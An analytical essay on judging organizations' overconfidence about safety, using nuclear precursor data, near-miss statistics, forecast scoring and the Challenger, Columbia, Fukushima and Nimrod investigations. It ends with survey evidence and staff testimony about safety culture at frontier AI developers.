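According to the Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts first discard reports of events that clearly pose little risk. For each remaining event, they take the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), mark the failed equipment as unavailable and recalculate the chance of core damage. If there was an initiating event, such as a power cut, the result is the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, the result is the increase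 in the probability of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Take the plant described earlier, with two backup generators. Suppose the grid fails and one generator doesn't start. The other has a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, and staff then have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. The chance that this would have ended in core damage was:

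0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

Now suppose there was no power cut, but an inspector discovers that one generator had been broken for 90 days. With one power cut every 20 years on average, the added risk was about:

0.05 × (90 ÷ 365) × 0.01 × 0.1 = 12 in a million

Both events are precursors, but the first was about 80 times as dangerous. Either event would be more dangerous if both generators could fail from the same cause.

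Adding up the probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The Commission summarized their estimate as 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The estimate was controversial because it was so high, and the later record partly supports its critics. At 1.7 per 1,000, American plants would have had about five more accidents in the next 3,000 reactor-years, but they had none. Either the estimate was too high or the plants became much safer after Three Mile Island, and both are plausible.

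Simply counting precursors can be misleading. The Commission found 74 between 2015 and 2024, but two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the industry could have had half as many precursors and almost the same risk.

The Commission found no significant trend in the number of precursors over the decade, and takes this as a sign that plants' risk management and its own oversight are working. But with so few events, even a rise from 30 in the first five years to 44 in the next five would not have been statistically significant.

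Precursors can still help to identify unusually dangerous plants, and so to estimate a firm's relative risk. The Commission lists 16 significant precursors between 1980 and 2024, four of them at one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. In the last, in 2002, workers found cracked nozzles and a badly degraded reactor lid, which added an estimated 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage. If each event had been equally likely to happen at any of 100 reactors, the chance of four or more happening at the same reactor would have been about 1 in 600. Davis-Besse was therefore probably more dangerous than the average plant, although it has never had a core-damage accident.

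### Do minor and major events share causes?

Precursor analysis uses a model to connect a particular failure to a particular accident. Many safety programmes rely instead on the common-cause hypothesis, a looser claim that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, proposed it in 1931. He also claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If he was right about the causes, a firm could prevent deaths by studying near misses.

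Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that most tests of the hypothesis that accidents and near misses have the same causes had confused the causes of accidents with their frequency and severity. For example, a driver trying to beat the train might cause a collision at a level crossing. The number of deaths then depends on the train's speed and how many passengers it carries. A near miss at the same crossing could have the same cause.

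Wright therefore compared causes directly, using 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused only damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned 750 causes to them from a list of 21. When two trained coders independently classified 14 of the incidents, they agreed on 78% of the causes. The averages Wright reports imply these shares:

| Type of cause | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Near misses |
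| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front-line actions, such as inattention or rule-breaking | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Local management, such as training and maintenance | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Company-level factors, such as procedures and design | 24% | 27% | 25% |
| Technical faults | 5% | 7% | 14% |

None of the four differences was statistically significant by Wright's standard. Of the 21 individual causes, only poor training, poor procedures and errors due to lack of knowledge differed significantly, and all three were more common in the incidents that hurt people. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

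That seems too generous. Wright lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25% to account for running four tests. This is a sensible way to avoid false discoveries, but it makes a hypothesis of no difference easier to support. The differences in local management and technical faults would both have been significant at 5%. With only 17 incidents in the most serious group, the study could also have missed large differences in rarer causes.

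The differences Wright did find may not be real either. Formal inquiries examined the serious accidents in depth, while drivers voluntarily reported many of the near misses. An inquiry is more likely than a driver to notice that a training course left something out. Wright compared shares of causes rather than total numbers to allow for this, but that doesn't help if deeper investigations find different kinds of causes.

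*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later study of trains passing red signals in the Netherlands, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Passing a red signal is a single type of event, so this result is consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis, which Wright attributes to the safety researcher Andrew Hale. Hale thinks a near miss is likely to share causes with a major accident only if it could have developed into one. At one Dutch chemical plant, he found that almost all injuries that caused time off work happened during activities such as walking or using the stairs. Preventing those injuries would do little to prevent an explosion, which is why BP's low injury rates were poor evidence of process safety.

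### Do firms with fewer incidents have fewer deaths?

Even if minor and major events share causes, the number of minor events may be a poor guide to the risk of a major one. Two studies found that incidents and deaths moved in opposite directions.

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) compared accident rates with fatal accident rates in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 between the two rates and say that construction sites with fewer reported incidents had higher death rates. But according to Wright, the data covered whole industries, so they can't show which building sites were dangerous. Saloniemi and Oksanen also found that the death rate in construction rose after building activity declined. A recession could produce the negative correlation if it makes workers less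 willing to report injuries while the death rate rises for some other reason.

The other study is by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal events with the risk of death for a passenger on a randomly chosen flight, using data from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlations were:

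| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

The evidence is too weak to support Dekker and Pitzer's conclusion that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. If the comparison covered ten airlines, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant.

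The differences in death rates were also mostly luck. Between 1987 and 1996, the large national airlines had 15 accidents that killed passengers, and Barnett and Wang found no significant difference in safety among the airlines. USAir's death rate was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were about equally safe, no measure could have predicted which would have the most deaths. The study gives no reason to use incident rates to rank airlines, but it doesn't show that such rates are useless in industries where firms differ more.

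Barnett and Wang also report that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the reported rate of incidents and accidents at large American airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Someone who judged safety by that rate would have thought that flying was becoming more dangerous.

### When a falling count means less reporting

The number of failures on record depends on how many happen and how many people report:

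recorded failures = actual failures × share reported

Suppose a plant's recorded failures fall from 100 to 60 from one year to the next. If staff reported half of all failures in both years, actual failures fell from 200 to 120. But if the share reported dropped from 50% to 30%, there were 200 failures in both years. Managers who assume that the share stayed the same may then become more confident about safety while learning about fewer of the failures that occur.

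Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so researchers can use them to check reported injury rates. Boone and van Ours (2003), in *Cyclical fluctuations in workplace accidents*, found that reported accident rates in rich countries were lower when unemployment was high or rising, but that fatal accident rates did not follow this pattern. They argue that reporting an accident damages a worker's reputation, which matters more when jobs are scarce. Reported accidents could also fall because firms may slow down or lay off inexperienced workers in a recession, but these changes would probably reduce deaths as well.

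Researchers could test for unreported injuries more directly by comparing a company's official injury log with medical insurance claims for the same workers. The claims would miss some injuries too, because a worker who hides an injury from the employer may not make a claim either.

Suppose a company with a good safety climate left half of its injuries out of the log, while one with a poor climate left out 80%. If each had 100 injuries, the first would record 50 and the second only 20, so the company with the poor climate would look two and a half times as safe. A bias like this would weaken the correlation between survey scores and official injury rates, so the surveys might predict actual injuries better than that correlation suggests.

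Outsiders can also find failures that a firm never reports. Of the ten precursors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified in 2024, one had no event report, and the regulator learned of it through an inspection. Automatic detection is more reliable where it exists, because a sensor on a railway signal, for example, doesn't depend on the driver admitting a mistake.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

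Two separate searches for the same kind of failure can show roughly how many both have missed. If the first search finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and m failures appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team searches a plant's maintenance records and finds 30 failures. A second team finds 20, including 12 (40%) of the first team's 30. If the second team also found 40% of all failures, its 20 are 40% of a total of 50. Together the teams found 38 different failures, so about 12 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many appear in a second catch.

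The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 73, so the teams may have missed anywhere from 4 to 35 failures.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that one team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other team found it. This is often untrue because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 subtle ones. On average, each team finds 26 failures, 17 of which the other team also finds, so the formula gives a total of about 40 instead of 100.

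Two teams that use the same keywords or rely on the same frightened witnesses will make similar errors. If the teams divide the work and look in different places, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. It is best to use very different methods on the same material, such as a keyword search and a close reading of a random sample. This would suit searches of AI systems' transcripts, like those Anthropic carried out in 2026.

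### Near misses as reassurance

A complete record of near misses helps only if people treat them as warnings. They may instead see each avoided accident as proof that the system is resilient.

A long run with few failures could have a similar effect. *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission* describes a simulation of a hazardous technology, its operator and its regulator. As engineers learn to prevent common failures, everyone perceives less risk. The regulator then trusts the operator more and accepts weaker protection against disasters, and industry standards change less often. A disaster follows once its likelihood exceeds the operator's capacity to prevent it. This response to success is an assumption built into the model's equations, so the simulation isn't evidence that people behave this way.

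Managers can reasonably find a near miss partly reassuring. The risk of a fire at a chemical plant is roughly the number of leaks multiplied by the chance that a leak ignites. If the plant has five leaks in a year and none ignites, its managers have some evidence that leaks seldom ignite, but also evidence that leaks are common. If they had expected one leak every ten years, they should usually conclude that the risk of fire is higher than they thought. Managers who notice only that nothing caught fire will instead become more confident that the plant is safe.

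Researchers can judge how a firm interprets a near miss by looking at what it does afterward. A firm that repairs the fault and looks for it elsewhere is treating the event as a warning, while a firm that relaxes its standards because the equipment survived, as NASA did when hot gas eroded the Shuttle's seals, is treating it as proof of resilience.

### Scoring forecasts of minor failures

An organization can also test its own judgment by forecasting minor failures before they happen. Staff might give the probability that each backup generator will fail its next test, or that each relief valve will stick. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts in 1950. For n forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is:

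Brier score = sum of (p − o)² ÷ n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

Suppose a plant tests 100 valves and 20 stick. Of these, 12 are among the plant's 20 old valves and 8 are among its 80 new ones. Three sets of forecasts would score as follows:

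| Forecast | Failures expected | Brier score | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for every valve | 5 | 0.1825 | 0.6 |
| 20% for every valve | 20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 60% for old valves, 10% for new ones | 20 | 0.12 | 0 |

The first forecaster is overconfident by a factor of four. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the error, because if each valve had an independent 5% chance of sticking, the chance of 20 or more failures would be less than one in a million. The second and third forecasters are equally well calibrated, but the third has a better Brier score because its forecasts show which valves need attention. The Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error, since forecasting 35% for every valve would score 0.1825, the same as forecasting 5%, so the plant should report both scores.

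The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare events. If no accident happens, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores even closer to zero, although one risk is 100 times the other. Staff should therefore forecast failures that are fairly common and could contribute to a major accident. Skill at predicting unrelated incidents, such as falls on the stairs, may be weak evidence that they can judge the risk of an explosion.

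Staff should record their forecasts before the tests, and someone outside the plant should count the failures. Otherwise, if managers predicted five stuck valves and 20 stuck, they could make their forecast look accurate by discouraging workers from reporting the other 15.

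## What accident investigations can and cannot show

Few firms record forecasts like these, so researchers who want to know what managers believed about a danger usually rely on memos, minutes and emails. Firms seldom show these documents to outsiders until an accident forces them to.

An accident investigation can recover the date of a warning, who received it, what they decided and the reasons they gave, whereas a survey shows roughly how safe staff felt in a particular month. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the commission that investigated Fukushima could call on the Japanese parliament's powers to obtain evidence. The British review of the Nimrod aircraft had no statutory powers, but the government promised that the reviewers would examine "all relevant papers" and interview people at the contractors, according to a ministry statement on WiredGov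 (2007). The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the records on the Challenger accident were extensive enough to show how an organization's culture affects its decisions.

### Turning files into data

To code the files for overconfidence, a researcher lists every dated decision about the hazard and, for each, records what evidence the decision-makers had, what risk they stated or implied, what they decided and why. The researcher then estimates the risk that this evidence supported, ignoring anything written after the decision.

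Researchers can compare the stated risk with that estimate and with the private papers to decide whether to code the decision as overconfidence, dishonesty or accepted risk. They have to code many decisions as unclear, because officials often write "acceptable" without giving a number.

Two people should code the same decisions separately. Simple agreement can flatter them, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

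kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 80% of the decisions overconfident and agree on 78% of all decisions. If they assigned labels at random at those same rates, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore only 0.31, because most of the agreement comes from both coders using the same label so often.

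### Challenger: how damage became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the Shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had been damaging them since 1981. After the seals failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986, many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (2015) rejected that account in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. According to a summary by Psych Safety, she found that managers broke no rules and did not understand that they were risking lives.

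Diane Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch decision to the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and decided that the Shuttle could tolerate it, and the flights continued. Reviewers used that decision as the standard for the next review. If they accept damage 30% worse at each review, after eight reviews they will accept damage about eight times as bad as the original, although no single step looks reckless.

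The warnings were also less clear at the time than they seem now. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less, which convinced engineers that their fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. The rest became routine, because damage was so frequent that it came to look like the machine's normal behaviour.

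Senior officials knew about the O-ring problem, but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". It can mislead people at the top even if nobody hides anything, because reviewers at each level treat the conclusions of the level below as evidence.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers warned about the cold the night before the launch but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The managers also counted on a second O-ring to hold if the first failed. Leveson and colleagues point out that the first ring's failure caused the second to fail, so the backup gave less protection than the managers thought. If Vaughan is right, the managers were overconfident rather than dishonest, but it would be wrong to code the engineers who objected as overconfident too.

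### Columbia: four reasons to keep flying

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the point where the tank joined the orbiter. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed such debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how NASA justified further flights after each earlier loss it had noticed from the ramp:

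| Launch | Foam lost | Grounds for flying again | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Technicians had repaired the orbiter | Nobody had fixed the cause |
| January 1990 | Part of the ramp, with five pits in nearby foam | New holes would let trapped gas escape | NASA had not confirmed that gas was the cause |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" | The two descriptions conflict |
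| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | No serious damage in 112 flights and no change in design | The design had changed, and earlier flights may have been lucky |

The 1992 entry shows why coders can't take an organization's labels at face value. NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a known and understood threat that was unlikely to recur. Foam kept coming off and NASA did not know why, so the foam loss did not meet that definition. Officials also did not knowingly accept the risk in the ordinary sense, because they had no realistic estimate of it to weigh against the benefits.

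After the foam loss in October 2002, a group that analysed launch photographs recommended classifying it as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. A board chaired by the Shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, instead asked for a study. The study was due after the next launch, and NASA later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

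At a review on 31 October 2002, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found seven such losses in 72 flights with adequate photographs, or about 10%. The office's implied 1% chance of loss has an overconfidence score of 1.0 when compared with that rate.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because it includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that NASA had not noticed. At the time of the review, NASA knew of four losses in 71 photographed flights, or 5.6%, which gives a score of 0.75. The safety office got a lower rate by starting its count just after the previous known loss and by including the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam loss. The Board called this "sleight-of-hand", which suggests dishonesty. Vaughan's theory suggests instead that people believed the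 figure, and only the analysts' private notes could show which explanation is right.

The Board also found pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied any undue pressure, but many staff disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported those staff.

In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the whole Shuttle fleet after finding cracks in fuel lines. Comparing that decision with its decisions about foam is useful because the organization, its leaders and its schedule were the same. Vaughan argues that NASA stopped for clear threats but not for ambiguous ones that the Shuttle seemed to be surviving. If so, a coder should record how NASA decided which problems were ambiguous, instead of giving the whole agency one score.

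The Board's report doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory. She worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes. The decisions and their dates support her account, but another sociologist might have selected different decisions or explained them differently.

Another difficulty is that all engineers revise their expectations when equipment behaves differently from the design, often rightly. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, judged that normalization of deviance, like normal accident theory and high-reliability research, had significant limitations as a basis for assessing risk. One way to separate learning from complacency is to ask whether the engineers could explain the damage and predict how bad it would get. According to the Board, NASA's engineers could describe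 what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why.

### Fukushima: a forecast that nobody acted on

In 2002, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant would reach at most 5.7 metres. The ground around the reactors was 10 metres above sea level. That July, a government panel warned that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan. The panel put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch.

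TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's scenario to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. They told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before TEPCO built any defences. The stated reason was that experts had not settled whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant.

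Asking for a study was reasonable, since seismologists did disagree, but the disagreement did not make the risk zero while the study went on. Suppose Muto had given the panel's forecast only a 10% chance of being right. The yearly chance of such an earthquake on the stretch off Fukushima would then have been:

0.1 × 0.06 ÷ 30 = 1 in 5,000

Some of those earthquakes would have caused smaller waves. Even so, 1 in 5,000 is twice the American goal for core damage from all causes combined, which is high enough to justify at least cheap precautions such as watertight doors.

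The Japanese parliament's commission called the accident man-made and blamed both TEPCO and its regulators. The documents strongly support the narrower claim that TEPCO had a warning and put off acting on it. They are less clear about why it delayed. Muto may have thought the wave very unlikely, or he may have thought it possible and accepted the risk for a few years. To tell which, a coder would need a record of how likely he thought the wave was, which the decision to commission a study doesn't provide.

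### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. British military rules required the aircraft to have a safety case, a document setting out the hazards and the argument that they are under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

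The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the review of the accident. His summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, the safety case became a paperwork exercise. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire shows only that the fleet's yearly risk was probably below 1 in 10. The relevant record was shorter, because BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent mid-air refuelling system in about 1989. Fifteen years without a fire would show only that the yearly risk was probably below 1 in 5.

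BAE, the ministry's team and QinetiQ should be coded differently. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and had deliberately not told its customer how many there were, which is evidence of dishonesty. The ministry's team and QinetiQ were "lulled into a false sense of security", which is closer to overconfidence, but they had also failed to check BAE's work. QinetiQ approved it without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team later classed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable".

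BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The cause is in some doubt because most of the wreckage disappeared. But the criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on what started the fire, because the unfinished hazard assessments were in the files either way.

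In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped to write the safety case, and few there knew it existed. He still thought the method invaluable if used properly, and proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" and giving operators a major role in writing them.

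### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it raises confidence in safety but has little power to reveal danger. They find examples in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents.

How much a favourable review should reassure anyone depends on how often dangerous designs pass it:

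strength of evidence = chance that a safe design passes ÷ chance that a dangerous design passes

Suppose engineers think a design has an 80% chance of being safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. A review passes 99% of safe designs and 95% of dangerous ones. A pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so the engineers should now be 81% sure. If they are 95% sure after the pass, the review has made them overconfident. Being 95% sure would be justified if the review passed only 20% of dangerous designs, because a pass would then multiply the odds by about five.

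The Nimrod safety case was close to worthless by this test, since the approvers would have signed almost anything. NASA's launch reviews were more demanding. They had four levels, and engineers were free to challenge one another, but the later levels relied on the same analysis as the earlier ones, so four approvals were not much better than one. Vaughan told Astronomy that people at NASA came to believe it would be safe to fly if they followed all the rules, so each extra procedure may have increased their confidence more than their knowledge.

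Few ideas from accident research can be tested by a firm before an accident, but a firm can test whether its design reviews catch faults. It can plant known faults in a sample of designs and count how many the reviewers find. It can also check how often past reviews led to a change. If reviewers have approved 200 designs in a row, all 200 may have been good, but planted faults would show whether the reviewers could have recognized a bad one.

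### Hindsight

Everyone who reads an accident file already knows the outcome. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Other groups were told that one of the other outcomes had happened, and they also thought that outcome had been more likely. In a further experiment, people asked to answer as if they didn't know the result still couldn't ignore it.

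Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People who believed an event had happened tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Witnesses who tell an investigator that they expected the accident may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

A coder who raised every risk estimate from 34% to 57% would add about 0.2 to each overconfidence score. That is trivial compared with the 3.9 for NASA's managers, but it matters for moderate scores such as the 0.75 for the foam forecast. Hindsight could also distort risk estimates for rare events much more. Fischhoff's outcomes were all fairly likely to begin with, but a coder who knows that a reactor melted down might easily estimate the risk as 1 in 20 when it was 1 in 1,000.

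The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a briefing on hindsight bias and tried to see the foam as NASA's engineers had seen it. Fischhoff's experiment suggests that trying may not be enough. Japanese judges have disagreed about what TEPCO's executives should have foreseen. A criminal court acquitted three of them in 2019, partly because it doubted that the government panel's forecast was reliable. A civil court found the same forecast credible in 2022 and ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2025. The judges all knew about the tsunami, so hindsight alone can't explain their disagreement, which shows how differently people can interpret the documents.

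### Selection and the missing comparison

Investigators look for faults in organizations that have had accidents. The terms of reference reproduced in *Nimrod Review* included examining responses to earlier incidents that might have revealed the danger. Examining past responses is a sensible way to prevent the next accident, but it almost guarantees a list of missed warnings. It can't show how many such warnings organizations that never had an accident also missed.

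Suppose researchers find that 90% of firms that had accidents had ignored warnings, and that 60% of similar accident-free firms had too. The finding that a firm ignored warnings then multiplies the odds that it belongs to the accident group by:

0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

If 90% of high-hazard technology firms that had accidents had ignored warnings, and 60% of accident-free firms had too, then learning that a firm ignored warnings raises its chance of an accident over the next ten years from a typical 1% to only about 1.5%. This calculation requires the rate among accident-free firms. If only 10% of them had ignored warnings, the odds of an accident would rise ninefold, and if 90% had, the odds wouldn't change.

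In the same figures, heeding warnings is more informative about a firm's risk than ignoring them. Only 10% of the accident firms had heeded their warnings, compared with 40% of the others, so learning that a firm heeded its warnings divides its odds of an accident by four and lowers its estimated risk from 1% to 0.25%. Firms that ignore warnings therefore have about six times the accident risk of firms that heed them. Managers have good reason to take warnings seriously, even though an outsider can learn little about a particular firm from one ignored warning.

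Even the gap between 90% and 60% could result from unequal investigation. Suppose every firm has ignored a warning at some point. If investigators spend a year on each accident firm and a week on each of the others, they might find the ignored warning in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The ratio would still be 1.5, although the two groups behaved identically.

Uneven searching affected the Columbia investigation too. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp were on Columbia's flights, but usable photographs of the ramp existed for 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30. The Board concluded that this difference probably explained the pattern, but it seems to explain only part of it. If foam loss was equally likely on every flight, the chance of finding at least five of the seven on Columbia is about 1% before allowing for the photographs and 5% after.

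### Fairer tests

Researchers can reduce bias in accident studies by matching each accident firm with one of similar size, age and technology that had no accident. They should choose the matches before reading any files, and spend the same amount of time searching each group's files. Suppose 90% of accident firms and 60% of the others showed signs of overconfidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 32 firms in each group. The chemical industry has had enough major accidents for such a study, but nuclear power and crewed spaceflight have not.

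The coders should not know which firms had accidents. An assistant can remove every document written after a cut-off date, disguise the names and mix the files from firms with and without accidents. Famous cases are hard to disguise, since a coder who reads about O-rings and cold weather will probably think of Challenger. Researchers can check the disguise by asking coders at the end to guess each outcome. If the coders are right much more than half the time, they may have recognized the cases, or the files may contain real signs of danger. Researchers should therefore also ask them what they based their guesses on.

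Estimates written before an accident are free of hindsight, although investigators can still choose the most damning ones. A 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and the Texas City refinery's safety plan predicted a death. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that damage to the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, and they attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. Their estimate gives a coder an independent view of what the evidence supported 12 years before Columbia's last launch. However, it fell far short of predicting disaster, and it covered the tiles but not the panels on the front of the wing, where the foam struck.

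A fair count of warnings would include those that no accident followed. If engineers at a plant write 50 alarming memos a year, it is not surprising that one describes the eventual accident, and a manager who acted on all 50 might have had to shut the plant. Researchers should draw a random sample of old warnings, including ones about other hazards, and check how many proved right.

The main obstacle to studying firms without accidents is access, because these firms have little reason to share their records. A regulator with inspection powers could pick a few of them at random each year and examine their records as thoroughly as it would after an accident.

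## Surveying staff at AI developers

Outsiders can rarely read an AI developer's internal files, but they could ask staff how safe the company seems to them. No developer or outside body appears to have published a validated safety culture survey of staff at frontier AI developers. Web and news searches in December 2026 found none, although a company may have run one and kept the results private.

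The closest thing to a survey of overconfidence about safety among AI developers' staff is a questionnaire from AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can fill it in anonymously. It covers the concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the survey relies on volunteers, doesn't compare companies and lets respondents leave out their employer's name. Checking that respondents are genuine also conflicts with anonymity. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction might put off a cautious employee.

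Other surveys covered different topics. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports the views of 51 experts, some from AI companies, on what developers should do rather than how safe developers are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how they use AI tools. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, sent Anthropic a questionnaire about its whistleblowing policy, but the company, rather than a sample of its staff, answered it.

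*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about doubting a sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers.

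### What staff have said

Most of the evidence is testimony. The Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees of frontier developers felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

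OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Delays are better evidence of concern than assurances, but neither reply shows whether executives underestimate the risk, since a company can delay a model and still think it is much less dangerous than it is.

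Other staff have described their leaders differently. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

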